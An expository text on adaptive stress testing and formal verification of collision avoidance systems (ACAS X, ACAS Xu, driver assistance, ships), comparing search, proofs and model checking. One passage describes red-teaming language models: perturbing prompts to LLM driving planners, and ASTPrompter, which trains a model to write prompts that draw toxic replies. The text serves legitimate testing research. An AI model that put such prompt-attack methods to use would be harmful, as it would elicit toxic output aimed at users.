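A reinforcement learning algorithm normally has access to the state of its environment before it acts. Lee and colleagues could not provide this access because the aircraft collision avoidance software they were testing came from the US Federal Aviation Administration as a compiled program that keeps internal variables from one call to the next and doesn't reveal them. The search also couldn't save the program's state and return to it later.

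Adaptive stress testing can control a simulator through the seeds of its pseudorandom number generator. A seed is an integer or list of integers that starts the generator, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. At each step, the search picks a seed instead of a disturbance. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from its own disturbance model, moves forward one step, and returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The search identifies each state by the list of seeds that led to it, and revisits a state by resetting the simulator and replaying those seeds.

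The search itself is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Each node of the tree is a list of seeds, and each branch adds one more. One iteration works like this:

1. **Selection.** Reset the simulator and start at the root. At each node, either try a new seed or follow the existing one with the highest score. The score is the average return that followed that seed so far, plus a bonus for seeds the search has seldom tried.
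2. **Expansion.** On reaching a list of seeds that isn't in the tree, add it as a node.
3. **Rollout.** Continue with random seeds until the run fails or reaches its time limit.
4. **Update.** Add up the rewards and adjust the average for every seed on the path through the tree.

The selection step needs a rule for choosing between new and old seeds because the supply of seeds is practically endless. A search that always tried a new seed would never learn which of the old ones were good. The rule, called progressive widening, allows a new seed only while a node has fewer than *k* × *N*^α seeds, where *N* is the number of visits to the node. Lee and colleagues used *k* = 0.5 and α = 0.85 in their two-aircraft tests, so a node with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.

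The bonus for neglected seeds is *c* × √(log *N* / *m*), where *N* is the number of visits to the node and *m* is the number of times the search has tried the seed there. In the reported work, *c* was set to 100. At a node with 100 visits, a seed with 4 tries gets a bonus of about 107, and one with 25 tries gets about 43. The search therefore picks the less-tried seed next unless its average return is lower than the other's by about 64 or more.

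The aim is to find the single best run, but a seed's average covers every run that followed it, including random rollouts that ended safely. A seed that leads to a likely failure only with the right continuation can therefore have a low average for a long time. Lee and colleagues record the best run separately, since it often turns up during a rollout and the tree would otherwise lose it. The output is that run's list of seeds, which anyone with the simulator can replay.

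This method suits large, closed software because the engineer only has to be able to reset the simulator, advance it, check whether the run has ended and set the random seed. Simulators often consist of many modules that each keep their own state, and the engineer does not have to collect those states. But every iteration simulates a complete run from the beginning. With 2,000 iterations of at most 50 steps, the two-aircraft tests needed up to 100,000 steps per encounter.

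Another drawback of seeds is that nearby ones, such as 41 and 42, produce unrelated gusts, so the search can't make a promising gust slightly weaker. It can only draw a new one. About one random run in 9,000 comes within 0.1 of (1, 1, 1) at all three steps. The tree helps by keeping a good first gust while it looks for a second, but it still finds each value by chance.

### Neural networks as the opponent

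Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network that outputs the disturbances directly, so training can adjust them by small amounts. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The car's driving program treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to follow, so it stopped for her, but it ignored anyone still on the kerb. At each step, the search chose two numbers for each pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of her position and speed. In the disturbance model, pedestrians held their course on average.

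The network took the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and output the mean of a normal distribution. The program drew the next disturbances from this distribution, and training shifted it towards disturbances that had earned more reward.

| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: score | Network: simulator steps | Network: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the reference line | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
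| One pedestrian, starting 4 m from it | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Scores nearer zero are better. Part of the gap between the tree search and the network comes from sensor noise. The most likely collisions involve almost no noise, but a random seed always produces a little, and it adds up over a long run. When Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search scores with the noise set to zero, the scores rose to −71, −15 and −104, still worse than the network's in every scenario. A single seed also sets the movements of both pedestrians, so the tree search couldn't improve one pedestrian's path without changing the other's.

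The saving in computation is less clear. Koren and colleagues report that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. Their figures support this for the first and third scenarios, but in the second the network needed 43%. They also multiplied the average number of steps in one tree search run by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single run took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps to find a collision in the three scenarios. Compared with a single run, the network needed about a sixth as many steps in the first scenario, 43 times as many in the second and a sixteenth as many in the third.

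These collisions may also not be the most likely ones, because Koren and colleagues penalised each disturbance by log(1 + *M*) instead of using the log-likelihood. Here *M* is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its expected value. For a normal distribution, the correct penalty is *M*²/2. In the gust example, their formula gives a total penalty of 2.08 for (1, 1, 1) and only 1.39 for (3, 0, 0), so it reverses the ranking and favours one violent push over three mild ones. It does avoid the trouble with units, because an expected disturbance has no penalty. The collisions it finds are real counterexamples in the simulator, but a search using the true likelihood might have ranked them differently.

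The network needed access to the simulator's state, which tree search does not, and like tree search, it handled only one starting position at a time. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) addressed both limitations with a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory at every step. Its inputs are the starting conditions and the disturbance it chose last, so the memory serves the same purpose as the list of seeds in tree search.

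The experiment varied the pedestrian's starting position in two directions, her speed, and the car's distance and speed. Dividing each of the five ranges into halves gives 32 regions. Dividing them into thirds gives 243, and the older methods would need a separate search for each one.

| Method | Regions with a collision, out of 32 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, one per region | 21 | −146 |
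| Earlier network, one per region | 29 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, one per region | 30 | −126 |
| One recurrent network for all starts, tested at the same 32 points | 25 | −99 |
| The same network, tested at many points in each region | 32 | −92 |

The single general network found the best-scoring collisions, and its best came from a start that wasn't one of the 32 points. But at those points it caused fewer collisions than the networks trained separately for each one. It succeeded in all 32 regions because it had many attempts in each, which the other methods didn't get. The penalty in this study was *M* itself, which penalizes (1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0) equally, so again the scores only approximate likelihood.

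### Looking for what a new version breaks

An engineer replacing an old system often cares more about failures the old system would have avoided than about failures in general. If adaptive stress testing runs only on the new system, the search might keep returning failures that both systems share, even if the engineer replays each one on the old system afterward.

Lee and colleagues' differential stress testing runs two simulators, one containing the system under test and the other the baseline. Both receive the same seeds, so the two systems meet the same disturbances as long as they behave alike. Once their behaviour diverges, each simulator draws disturbances that suit its own situation. The reward is the usual one for the system under test, minus the terminal reward for the baseline, plus the log-likelihoods of both runs. It therefore rises when the system under test fails and falls when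 the baseline fails. The pair of simulators still accepts a seed and returns a reward, so the tree search needs no changes.

Suppose the new drone hits the wall when all three gusts add up to at least 3, and the old drone hits it when the first two add up to at least 1.5. The new drone's most likely failure, (1, 1, 1), also makes the old drone hit the wall. The most likely failure that only the new drone has is right next to (0.75, 0.75, 1.5), which is 83% as likely as (1, 1, 1). Replaying (1, 1, 1) on both drones would never reveal this failure.

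In ordinary stress testing, the miss distance drops out of the reward once a run fails. In the differential version, the baseline's miss distance remains as a positive reward, so a path scores higher if it keeps the old system far from failure than if it keeps it only just safe. If the drone example measured the old drone's miss distance in a unit ten times smaller, the path with the highest return would be near (−0.7, −0.7, 4.3) and about 3,500 times less likely than the one above. Capping the baseline's term would limit this effect.

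### Ships and language models

Recent work applies the method to systems whose parts come from different makers. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test a ship's collision avoidance system in a co-simulation. Separately built models of parts such as the engine, rudder and autopilot exchange signals at set moments without exposing their internal state. The search steers two other ships. It uses a recurrent network because a trained network can be reused in new encounters, whereas tree search over seeds starts again for each one.

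They also changed when the opponent acts. In earlier maritime studies, the search set a ship's accelerations at fixed intervals, and the ship could end up steering continuously at its target, which few real ships would do. In their study, each ship follows waypoints, and the search can choose a new waypoint only when the ship reaches the current one. An earlier version with a single opposing ship had produced near-collisions but no collisions.

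Sitorus and colleagues report that their network worked across different encounters and remained effective with another version of the avoidance system. They trained it on a simple system that they already knew responds to only one threatening ship at a time. Their result shows that the search can exploit a known weakness, which is easier than discovering one in a mature product. *Dynasto* (2026) divides the work similarly in automated driving, using reinforcement learning to control the other vehicles and an evolutionary algorithm to search over the starting conditions, in order to find a variety of plausible failures.

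Researchers have also stress-tested planners built on large language models, which read a description of a scene and answer with an action. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) had models drive on a simulated highway by choosing to change lanes, accelerate, decelerate or hold steady. They froze the simulation at one moment and used tree search to vary the prompt. The search could remove one of four kinds of sensor reading, add noise, shuffle the details, drop the worked examples, or switch between an aggressive and a conservative instruction. These choices allow 240 prompt settings, and the model answered five times for each.

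Unlike the standard reward, the one Chakraborty and colleagues use measures the change in how undesirable the answers are, based on either the inconsistency of the five answers or the harm the chosen actions would do in the simulator. It also has no likelihood term, so it does not account for whether speed readings or position readings fail more often in practice. They note that a penalty for unlikely faults could be added. Without one, the search looks for bad behaviour but not for the most likely bad behaviour, which makes it closer to falsification.

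The search covered 20 frozen moments for each of three small open models. Across five answers per prompt, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) gave more than two different actions in about 60% of prompt settings, Dolphin 3.0 (8 billion) in about 52%, and Qwen 3.0 (8 billion) in about 24%. These rates may not hold for larger models.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that partial searches, covering 60 of the 240 settings, were an efficient substitute for complete ones, because both found about the same share of inconsistent settings, roughly 45% overall. But a random sample of 60 settings would be expected to contain that share too, and a search that steered towards bad settings should have found a higher one. The result supports testing a sample, but gives little support for using tree search to choose it.

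Chakraborty and colleagues also used the finished trees to predict when a model would be inconsistent in new scenes, by looking up the most similar scene already searched. They scored the predictions by the chance that an inconsistent moment ranks above a consistent one, so guessing would score 50%. Complete trees scored 85% for Qwen, 63% for Llama and 56% for Dolphin. With partial trees, Llama's score was 45% for one design and 88% for another, so the measurements are probably noisy. Prompts built from the trees could make Qwen crash during continuous driving, but not consistently. The search controlled only what the model was told, not the other cars, and they name controlling both as future work.

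*ASTPrompter* (Hardy and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to write prompts that draw toxic replies from another. The prompts serve as the disturbances, and the method aims for likely ones, meaning low-perplexity text that a language model rates as probable. Calculating perplexity requires the probabilities of individual words or word fragments, which many commercial models don't provide.

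## What did stress testing and formal proof each find in the same aircraft collision avoidance system?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large aircraft have to carry. ACAS X allows a rare direct comparison between searching for failures and proving their absence, because separate teams working with the FAA did both during its development. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard on 20 September 2018.

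### How ACAS X gives advice

TCAS and ACAS X monitor nearby aircraft and tell the pilot what to do if a collision looks possible, typically 20 to 40 seconds ahead. The instruction, called a resolution advisory, covers only vertical speed, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The system can later strengthen an advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction. The designers expect a pilot to start responding within five seconds, or within three if the advisory later changes. Aircraft also exchange messages so that two of them are not told to move in the same direction.

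ACAS X chooses its advisories using a large table of scores. To produce the table, the designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory leads to various next states with known probabilities. A computer then worked backwards from the possible outcomes to score every advisory in every state, with a large penalty for a near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and a small one for an alert. Once a second, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best score. Because the design accepts a little risk in return for fewer needless alerts, an advisory that looks risky isn't always a mistake.

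### What the stress tests found

Lee and colleagues ran the same FAA software on every simulated aircraft. In the two-aircraft tests, they took starting positions from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar recordings of US airspace. They chose starts that were realistic but likely to lead to a near collision. Each start then stayed fixed while the search controlled how each pilot would turn, climb and accelerate without an advisory. Sensors had no noise, and pilots complied perfectly with advisories after the expected delay.

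Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulated runs each, and found a near collision in 18 of them. The search was designed to cause failures, so this is not a failure rate. In a set of nearly six million ordinary simulated encounters that they cite, the probability of a near collision was 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS.

Several of the 18 cases depended on a pilot's delay in responding. In one, aircraft 1 received an advisory to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot responded. Aircraft 1 then began climbing from below the other aircraft, and the advisory was reversed too late. In other cases, an aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate, or a pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory and then complied. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated vertically towards one it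 was about to pass. Lee and colleagues considered such flying very rare. It would be rarer still with the earlier traffic alerts that warn real pilots of nearby aircraft, which the simulator left out.

In the three-aircraft tests, the aircraft started equally spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre. The search used 1,000 runs for each of 100 encounters and found near collisions in 25 of them. In some of those 25, all three aircraft received the same instruction and closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation.

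The cause was that ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that determine which aircraft in each pair goes above the other. With three aircraft, this normally puts one on top, one at the bottom and one in the middle. The middle aircraft receives conflicting messages and stays level while the others go around it. But the pairwise choices can also form a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Each aircraft then receives conflicting messages, so all three stay level. Two of the eight possible combinations of choices are circular.

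The probability density of this path was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, against 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft was squeezed between two others. The runs were about the same length, so the densities are roughly comparable, and the coordination failure is much more likely. The ACAS X developers told Lee and colleagues that they already knew about the coordination failure and that both the TCAS and ACAS X teams were addressing it.

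### Where ACAS X was worse than TCAS

Lee and colleagues also used differential stress testing to find encounters that ended in a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. They searched from 2,700 two-aircraft starting conditions and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near collision. When they reversed the roles of the two systems, 39 paths ended in a near collision under TCAS but not under ACAS X.

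Lee and colleagues present this as 39% more failures for TCAS, in line with other studies that found ACAS X safer. But the 28 ACAS X paths came from 10 starts and the 39 TCAS paths from 22, so many were probably variations of one another. The number of starts is the better measure, though the counts are small and still depend on how well each search worked.

ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which reduces needless alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one failure, an aircraft climbed at more than 80 feet per second while turning towards another. TCAS alerted both pilots early enough to avoid a near collision, but ACAS X did not.

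TCAS had a different weakness. In one nearly head-on encounter, it issued its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so complying brought them closer together. It then reversed the advisories, but the pilots' delay caused a second crossing and then a third, when the near collision occurred. ACAS X advised the aircraft to cross slightly earlier and kept to that advice.

In a separate test, tree search and plain random sampling were given the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. Tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none at any of the time limits tried. Both methods started from fixed positions, so the result doesn't rule out finding near collisions in ACAS X through random simulation, which produced enough of them in the six million ordinary encounters to estimate a rate.

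Lee and colleagues reported their results to the ACAS X developers, who used them to inform development and assess the remaining risk.

### Proving which advice is safe

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) based their proofs on a model of an encounter instead of running the ACAS X software. The model is a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions (the advisories) with continuous motion (the aircraft). For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice can't have a near collision. They proved this with KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step of such proofs.

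According to the theorem, no near collision can occur if the first advisory is safe for the current position and every later one is safe when the system issues it. This holds for any number of advisories and every way the pilot may comply. For example, a pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute may climb faster or accelerate harder than the minimum.

A calculation with their equations shows that the pilot's delay has a large effect on the safe region. Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same altitude, and one is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating to that speed at a quarter of gravity takes about 3 seconds and leaves the aircraft 39 feet lower than if it had climbed at full speed from the start. It has then climbed 25*t* − 39 feet by time *t*, so it is 100 feet above the other aircraft 5.6 seconds after it starts to climb. The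 advice is safe if the aircraft are at least 5.6 seconds from overlapping horizontally when the climb starts.

If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the time needed rises to 10.6 seconds. But the proof also has to cover pilots who accelerate the wrong way during the delay, and if the model lets them accelerate downward at half of gravity for those five seconds, the time needed is about 45 seconds. ACAS X usually alerts 20 to 40 seconds ahead, so its ordinary climb advisory could not pass the test under that assumption. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such a pilot may be unrealistic. Stress testing would give the dive a very low likelihood, but a proof has to treat it like any other behaviour the model permits.

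To make the proof manageable, they also assumed that:

- there is only one other aircraft (the intruder), which keeps a constant vertical speed;
- neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed;
- the system knows every position and speed exactly.

### Checking 648 billion table entries

The theorem describes safe advice but doesn't show that ACAS X gives it. To check, Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advice in the table of version 13 ("Run 13"), which Lee and colleagues also used in their two- and three-aircraft tests. The table covers more than 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. The check took about eight days on ten 48-core computers.

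The formal analysis flagged a state as a counterexample when the table's advice failed the safety condition but another available advisory would have passed it. Most of these counterexamples are not runs that end in a near collision. The condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so advice that fails it may still be safe.

The first check tested whether an advisory would be safe if the pilot followed it forever. It covered about 196 billion states in which no advisory was already active. Under each of 16 assumptions about pilots, it flagged about 15 billion of these states. Jeannin and colleagues turned many of them into test encounters for the full system, which often avoided the collision by issuing a later advisory. ACAS X often deliberately starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary.

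They therefore proved a second, more lenient condition, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still correct it. This reduced the flagged states to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions. The two extremes assumed the same delays, five seconds for the first advisory and seven for the next, but differed in how hard the pilot could accelerate when not following an advisory, from almost nothing to half the acceleration of gravity.

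In one state flagged by the first check, ACAS X causes a problem. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 600 feet above it and 4,000 feet away, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two will pass in 20 seconds. If the pilot keeps climbing, the aircraft crosses the intruder's altitude while they are still nearly 2,000 feet apart and is 560 feet above it when they pass. The table's advice is "do not climb". The aircraft levels off within about 4 seconds, the intruder keeps descending, and they pass about 32 feet apart unless a later advisory intervenes. The ACAS X developers had independently found this behaviour in simulation, and Jeannin and colleagues reported that the developers were addressing it in a later version.

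The second check found a case that no later advisory can correct. An aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and 300 feet above it an intruder is descending at 3,000. The table advises maintaining the descent. But the fastest descent ACAS X can advise is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder catches up, and seven seconds after the first advisory it is too late to switch to a climb. An immediate "do not descend" or climb advisory would have been safe.

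Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test rather than a verification. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the table's entries, and they had no guarantee about the interpolated values. Their check also covered only the tables at the core of the system, not the additional rules that help it choose an advisory.

### Calculating the chance of a near collision

A proof of safety can't cover a pilot who ignores advisories, because some near collisions will then be unavoidable. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates how likely a failure is by going through every state and transition of a finite model. Because they didn't have access to the current ACAS X tables, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied it to an earlier version, rebuilding the table from the published description.

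The model contains two aircraft that will be in the same horizontal position in 40 seconds, so only vertical motion matters. Both vertical speeds change at random. After the system issues a first advisory, the pilot has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow it.

From the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision was 6.9 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded immediately, the probability was 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. Delayed or missing responses therefore caused almost all the near collisions in this model, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that several failures depended on the response delay.

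von Essen and Giannakopoulou then looked at the likeliest near collisions with an immediate response. In one, an aircraft is climbing from 1,000 feet below the intruder and would pass well above it. The intruder begins to climb, so ACAS X tells the pilot to descend when the aircraft is only 50 feet above the intruder. At that moment the intruder's climb begins to slow, and the two end up 100 feet apart. They found it encouraging that the likeliest failure needed the intruder to change its behaviour twice at exactly the wrong times.

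The model checker also found undesirable behaviour short of a collision. The system gave no advisory when both aircraft were level, less than 100 feet apart vertically and within about 12 seconds of passing. The chance of reaching such a situation, with no advisory and a substantial risk of a near collision, was at most 0.3% from any starting state. In another case, ACAS X advised the pilot to climb, withdrew the advice two seconds later, and a second after that advised the pilot to descend. The scoring may encourage this because it penalises withdrawing an advisory and issuing a new one less than reversing it.

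An exhaustive calculation is exact only for the finite model, and here the result depended on how finely the model divided heights and speeds. For the same ACAS X table, the average probability of a near collision was 4.9 in 10,000 on a coarse grid and 2.9 in 10,000 on a much finer one. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also simulated the original equations without a grid, in about 38.8 million runs, and got about 2.5 in 10,000.

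*Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) came closer to the aim of adaptive stress testing because it calculated both the probability of an event and the most likely sequence of states leading to it. That sequence is certain to be the most likely one only if the model is small enough to search exhaustively.

### ACAS Xu and its neural networks

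The version for drones, ACAS Xu, also advises horizontal turns. Its table was so large that researchers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks that take up about a thousandth of the space. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

The first proofs, made in 2017 with a tool called Reluplex, were about single networks, which became a standard benchmark for neural network verification. One property was that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Such a property covers a single decision, not the closed loop of network and aircraft.

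Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole loop was safe. They assumed conditions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, a pilot or autopilot that follows advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They also rounded the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network, so the network gives one answer for each grid cell.

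Their method starts from every possible near collision and works backwards, one second at a time:

1. Calculate all the states from which the aircraft could have arrived here after a given turn command.
2. Run the networks on each grid cell that contains such states, and discard the cells in which they would have given a different command.
3. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system would not yet have been active.

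If every chain ends before reaching the starting distance, the rounded system is safe. If one reaches it, the rounded system has a route to a near collision. Bak and Tran replay that route on the original networks, and if it doesn't lead to a near collision there, they make the grid finer and try again.

The proof failed, usually within a minute, and the runs also failed when replayed on the original networks. In one, a fast intruder approached a slow drone, which began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but couldn't get out of the way. In another, the drone was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. A system can cause such collisions even if it reduces the total number. In a third, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder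 jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think that jump is a likely cause.

A formal proof showed that the rounded system is safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes, and its result doesn't carry over to the original networks. It also checks for a near collision only once per second, and two aircraft approaching head-on at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, between checks.

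Random simulation found some near collisions but missed the less obvious ones. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and found about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million. In another 150 million, with the aircraft approaching each other vertically, they found only 0.07 per 1.5 million, or about seven in total. In every near collision that random simulation found at the same altitude, the intruder flew faster than 927 feet per second and the drone slower than 453. The backward method found one with an intruder at 390 feet per second and another with a drone at 882.

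An engineer relying on the simulations might therefore have concluded that only slow drones and very fast intruders were a problem. But Bak and Tran compared their method with random sampling, not with a guided search such as adaptive stress testing, so their results don't show whether a good guided search would have found the same cases. Their method also relied on a simple flight model with few variables, which a full simulator would not provide.

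### The methods side by side

| Study | What it modelled | What it found | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2018, stress testing | Compiled ACAS X software; two or three manoeuvring aircraft; perfect sensors and compliant pilots | 18 and 25 near collisions in 100 encounters each, including the three-aircraft coordination failure | Failures from other starting positions or from sensor noise; whether unsuccessful searches meant safety |
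| Jeannin and colleagues, 2016, theorem proving and table check | Core tables; one intruder with constant vertical speed; no turns | Proved safe regions; up to 899 million states whose advice might be impossible to correct | Turning or vertically accelerating intruders, third aircraft, values between table entries |
| von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014, probabilistic model checking | A rebuilt earlier version; vertical motion only; random pilot delay | Probabilities of near collision; missing and repeatedly changing advisories | The actual tables, horizontal manoeuvres, effects finer than the grid |
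| Bak and Tran, 2022, backward reachability | Early ACAS Xu networks; straight-flying intruder; perfect sensors | Near collisions on the original networks; a limited safety proof for the rounded system | Manoeuvring intruders, near collisions between one-second checks |

The closest comparison is between the stress testing by Lee and colleagues and the proof by Jeannin and colleagues, since both examined Run 13. They found mostly different problems. Many of the two-aircraft failures from stress testing involved turns or sudden changes in an intruder's vertical speed, which the proof's model excludes. The model also has only one intruder and can't represent the advisory that ACAS X uses for several intruders, so the proof could not have found the three-aircraft failure.

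Stress testing is poorly suited to finding a bad first advisory that a later one usually corrects, because the run then ends safely. The table check flags such advice directly. It covered billions of states, while stress testing began from 100 starting positions. But the table check can't determine how many of the flagged states would lead to a collision in the full system.

It is less clear whether either method found anything important that the developers would otherwise have missed. The developers already knew about the three-aircraft failure and had found the "do not climb" case by simulation. Both methods independently found known problems, which is good evidence that they work but weak evidence that they were needed.

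In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer argue that earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, which limits how far the guarantees apply in real airspace. This is the proofs' main limitation, and they address it by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder also makes decisions.

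More recent work has mostly reused the earlier models. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the first theorem of Jeannin and colleagues as a test case for transferring a safety proof from one version of a model to another. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper about certifying neural networks, uses HCAS and VCAS, open-source networks inspired by early prototypes of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa (the version for large aircraft). Neither paper tests the system that airlines would fly.

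Evidence about the real system comes from flight tests. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that the ACAS Xa team ran two major developmental flight tests and a nine-month operational evaluation across the United States. Developmental tests use a few scripted encounters in which the aircraft can always keep a safe distance, so they can't recreate the near collisions that the searches and proofs found.

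## Which failures do searches find that component-by-component proofs miss?

In stress testing of ACAS X, three aircraft closed in on one another even though each was following the system's coordination rules, which normally work for two aircraft. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues that failures like this are a distinct class, and that engineers can't prevent them by checking each component more carefully.

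### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson's argument depends on a distinction between reliability and safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but safety depends on the whole system in its surroundings. A valve that always opens on command is reliable, but whether opening it is safe depends on what is in the pipe. More reliable components therefore don't necessarily make a safer system.

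One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the most probable cause was a brief false signal from sensors in the landing legs as the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Sensors of that type often produce such signals, but the software's written requirements didn't include ignoring them.

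Leveson sees software as a major reason such accidents matter more than they used to. A program doesn't wear out as a bearing does, so a dangerous program is usually one whose requirements left something out. Her hazard analysis method, STPA, starts from the losses engineers want to prevent and works down to the individual commands in the system. For each command, engineers ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon.

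The argument is strong against a project that proves each component correct and stops there. It is weaker against a compositional proof, because the system can't violate the proved requirement if the proof has no gaps, every component keeps its contract and every assumption is true. Failures can still escape such a proof, or prevent anyone from completing it, for three reasons:

- An assumption is false. The lander's software relied on a touchdown signal meaning touchdown, and the proof about the invented car relied on an unbroken view of the pedestrian.
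- A system-level requirement is missing. Nobody wrote down what the system as a whole should do in some situation, so no proof covers it.
- A component has no usable contract. Nobody can state what it guarantees, and under which conditions, in terms that a proof could use. Many neural networks that interpret camera images have this problem.

Once engineers know that an assumption is false, they can correct it by writing a richer contract. If a requirement is missing, someone has to think of it. A component without a usable contract may need heavy testing, a monitor or a replacement.

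### Driver-assistance features that overrule one another

Carmakers often build driver assistance from separate features, each with its own requirements. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) tested SafeDrive, a four-feature system from the Luxembourg company IEE. Cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, traffic sign recognition obeys signs and lights, pedestrian protection brakes for people, and emergency braking brakes for everything else. All four can command the brakes and the throttle, and two can also steer. At every time step, an integration component combines their commands and determines what the car does.

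The features can conflict even when each does its job. If the car ahead speeds up to get through an orange light, cruise control commands acceleration while sign recognition commands braking. Cruise control can also override an emergency stop by matching the speed of the car in front. Pedestrian protection and emergency braking both command acceleration once a danger has passed, to restore the earlier speed. So if a pedestrian steps clear while an obstacle is still ahead, pedestrian protection could command acceleration while emergency braking commands braking.

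IEE's engineers had two versions of the system, with different rules for the conflicts they already knew about. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues searched both versions for conflicts that the rules didn't handle. They connected a driving simulator to executable models of the features, which engineers build before they design the production software. For each run, the search chose nine values: the pedestrian's starting position (two numbers), direction and speed; the speeds of the test car and the car ahead; the positions of the car ahead and a traffic sign; and one of ten levels of fog.

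The score that guided the search combined three measures:

- how close the run came to a branch of the integration component's code that no earlier run had taken
- how close the car came to violating a safety requirement
- how close the integration component came to replacing a feature's command with a less safe one.

A search only for new branches could stop after one harmless run through each, and a search only for violations could keep returning crashes in which no features conflict. Combining the measures produces many separate goals. A genetic algorithm, which makes new tests by altering and recombining the best existing ones, works toward all of them at once. Because simulations are slow, in each round it keeps only the few tests closest to meeting the goals.

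On average, the search found 5.9 undesired interactions in one version and 7.2 in the other. IEE's engineers confirmed that these were real faults they hadn't known about. Searches guided only by code coverage or only by closeness to failure found fewer than half as many. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared searches only with each other and didn't try to prove the integration component correct, so their results don't show that a proof would have missed the faults.

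An attempted proof might well have exposed some of these failures. The features' contracts cover commands, not what the brakes do, so proving that the car won't hit a pedestrian requires a step from "pedestrian protection commands 80% braking" to "the brakes apply at least 80%". That step depends on a guarantee about the integration component, such as that it never brakes less than pedestrian protection commands. Once someone has written this guarantee down, checking the component's rules against it should be fairly easy. If the rules violate it, the proof fails at that step, which shows where the problem is.

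Writing a contract for the orange light is harder. A sensible rule is to brake if the car can stop safely and otherwise to follow the car ahead. Whether it can stop safely depends on its speed and position, the distance to the car behind, the shape of the road and the weather, so a contract would need a model of all of these. The underlying problem was that the engineers had specified what each feature should do and had safety requirements for the whole car, but hadn't specified which feature's command should take priority in every conflict.

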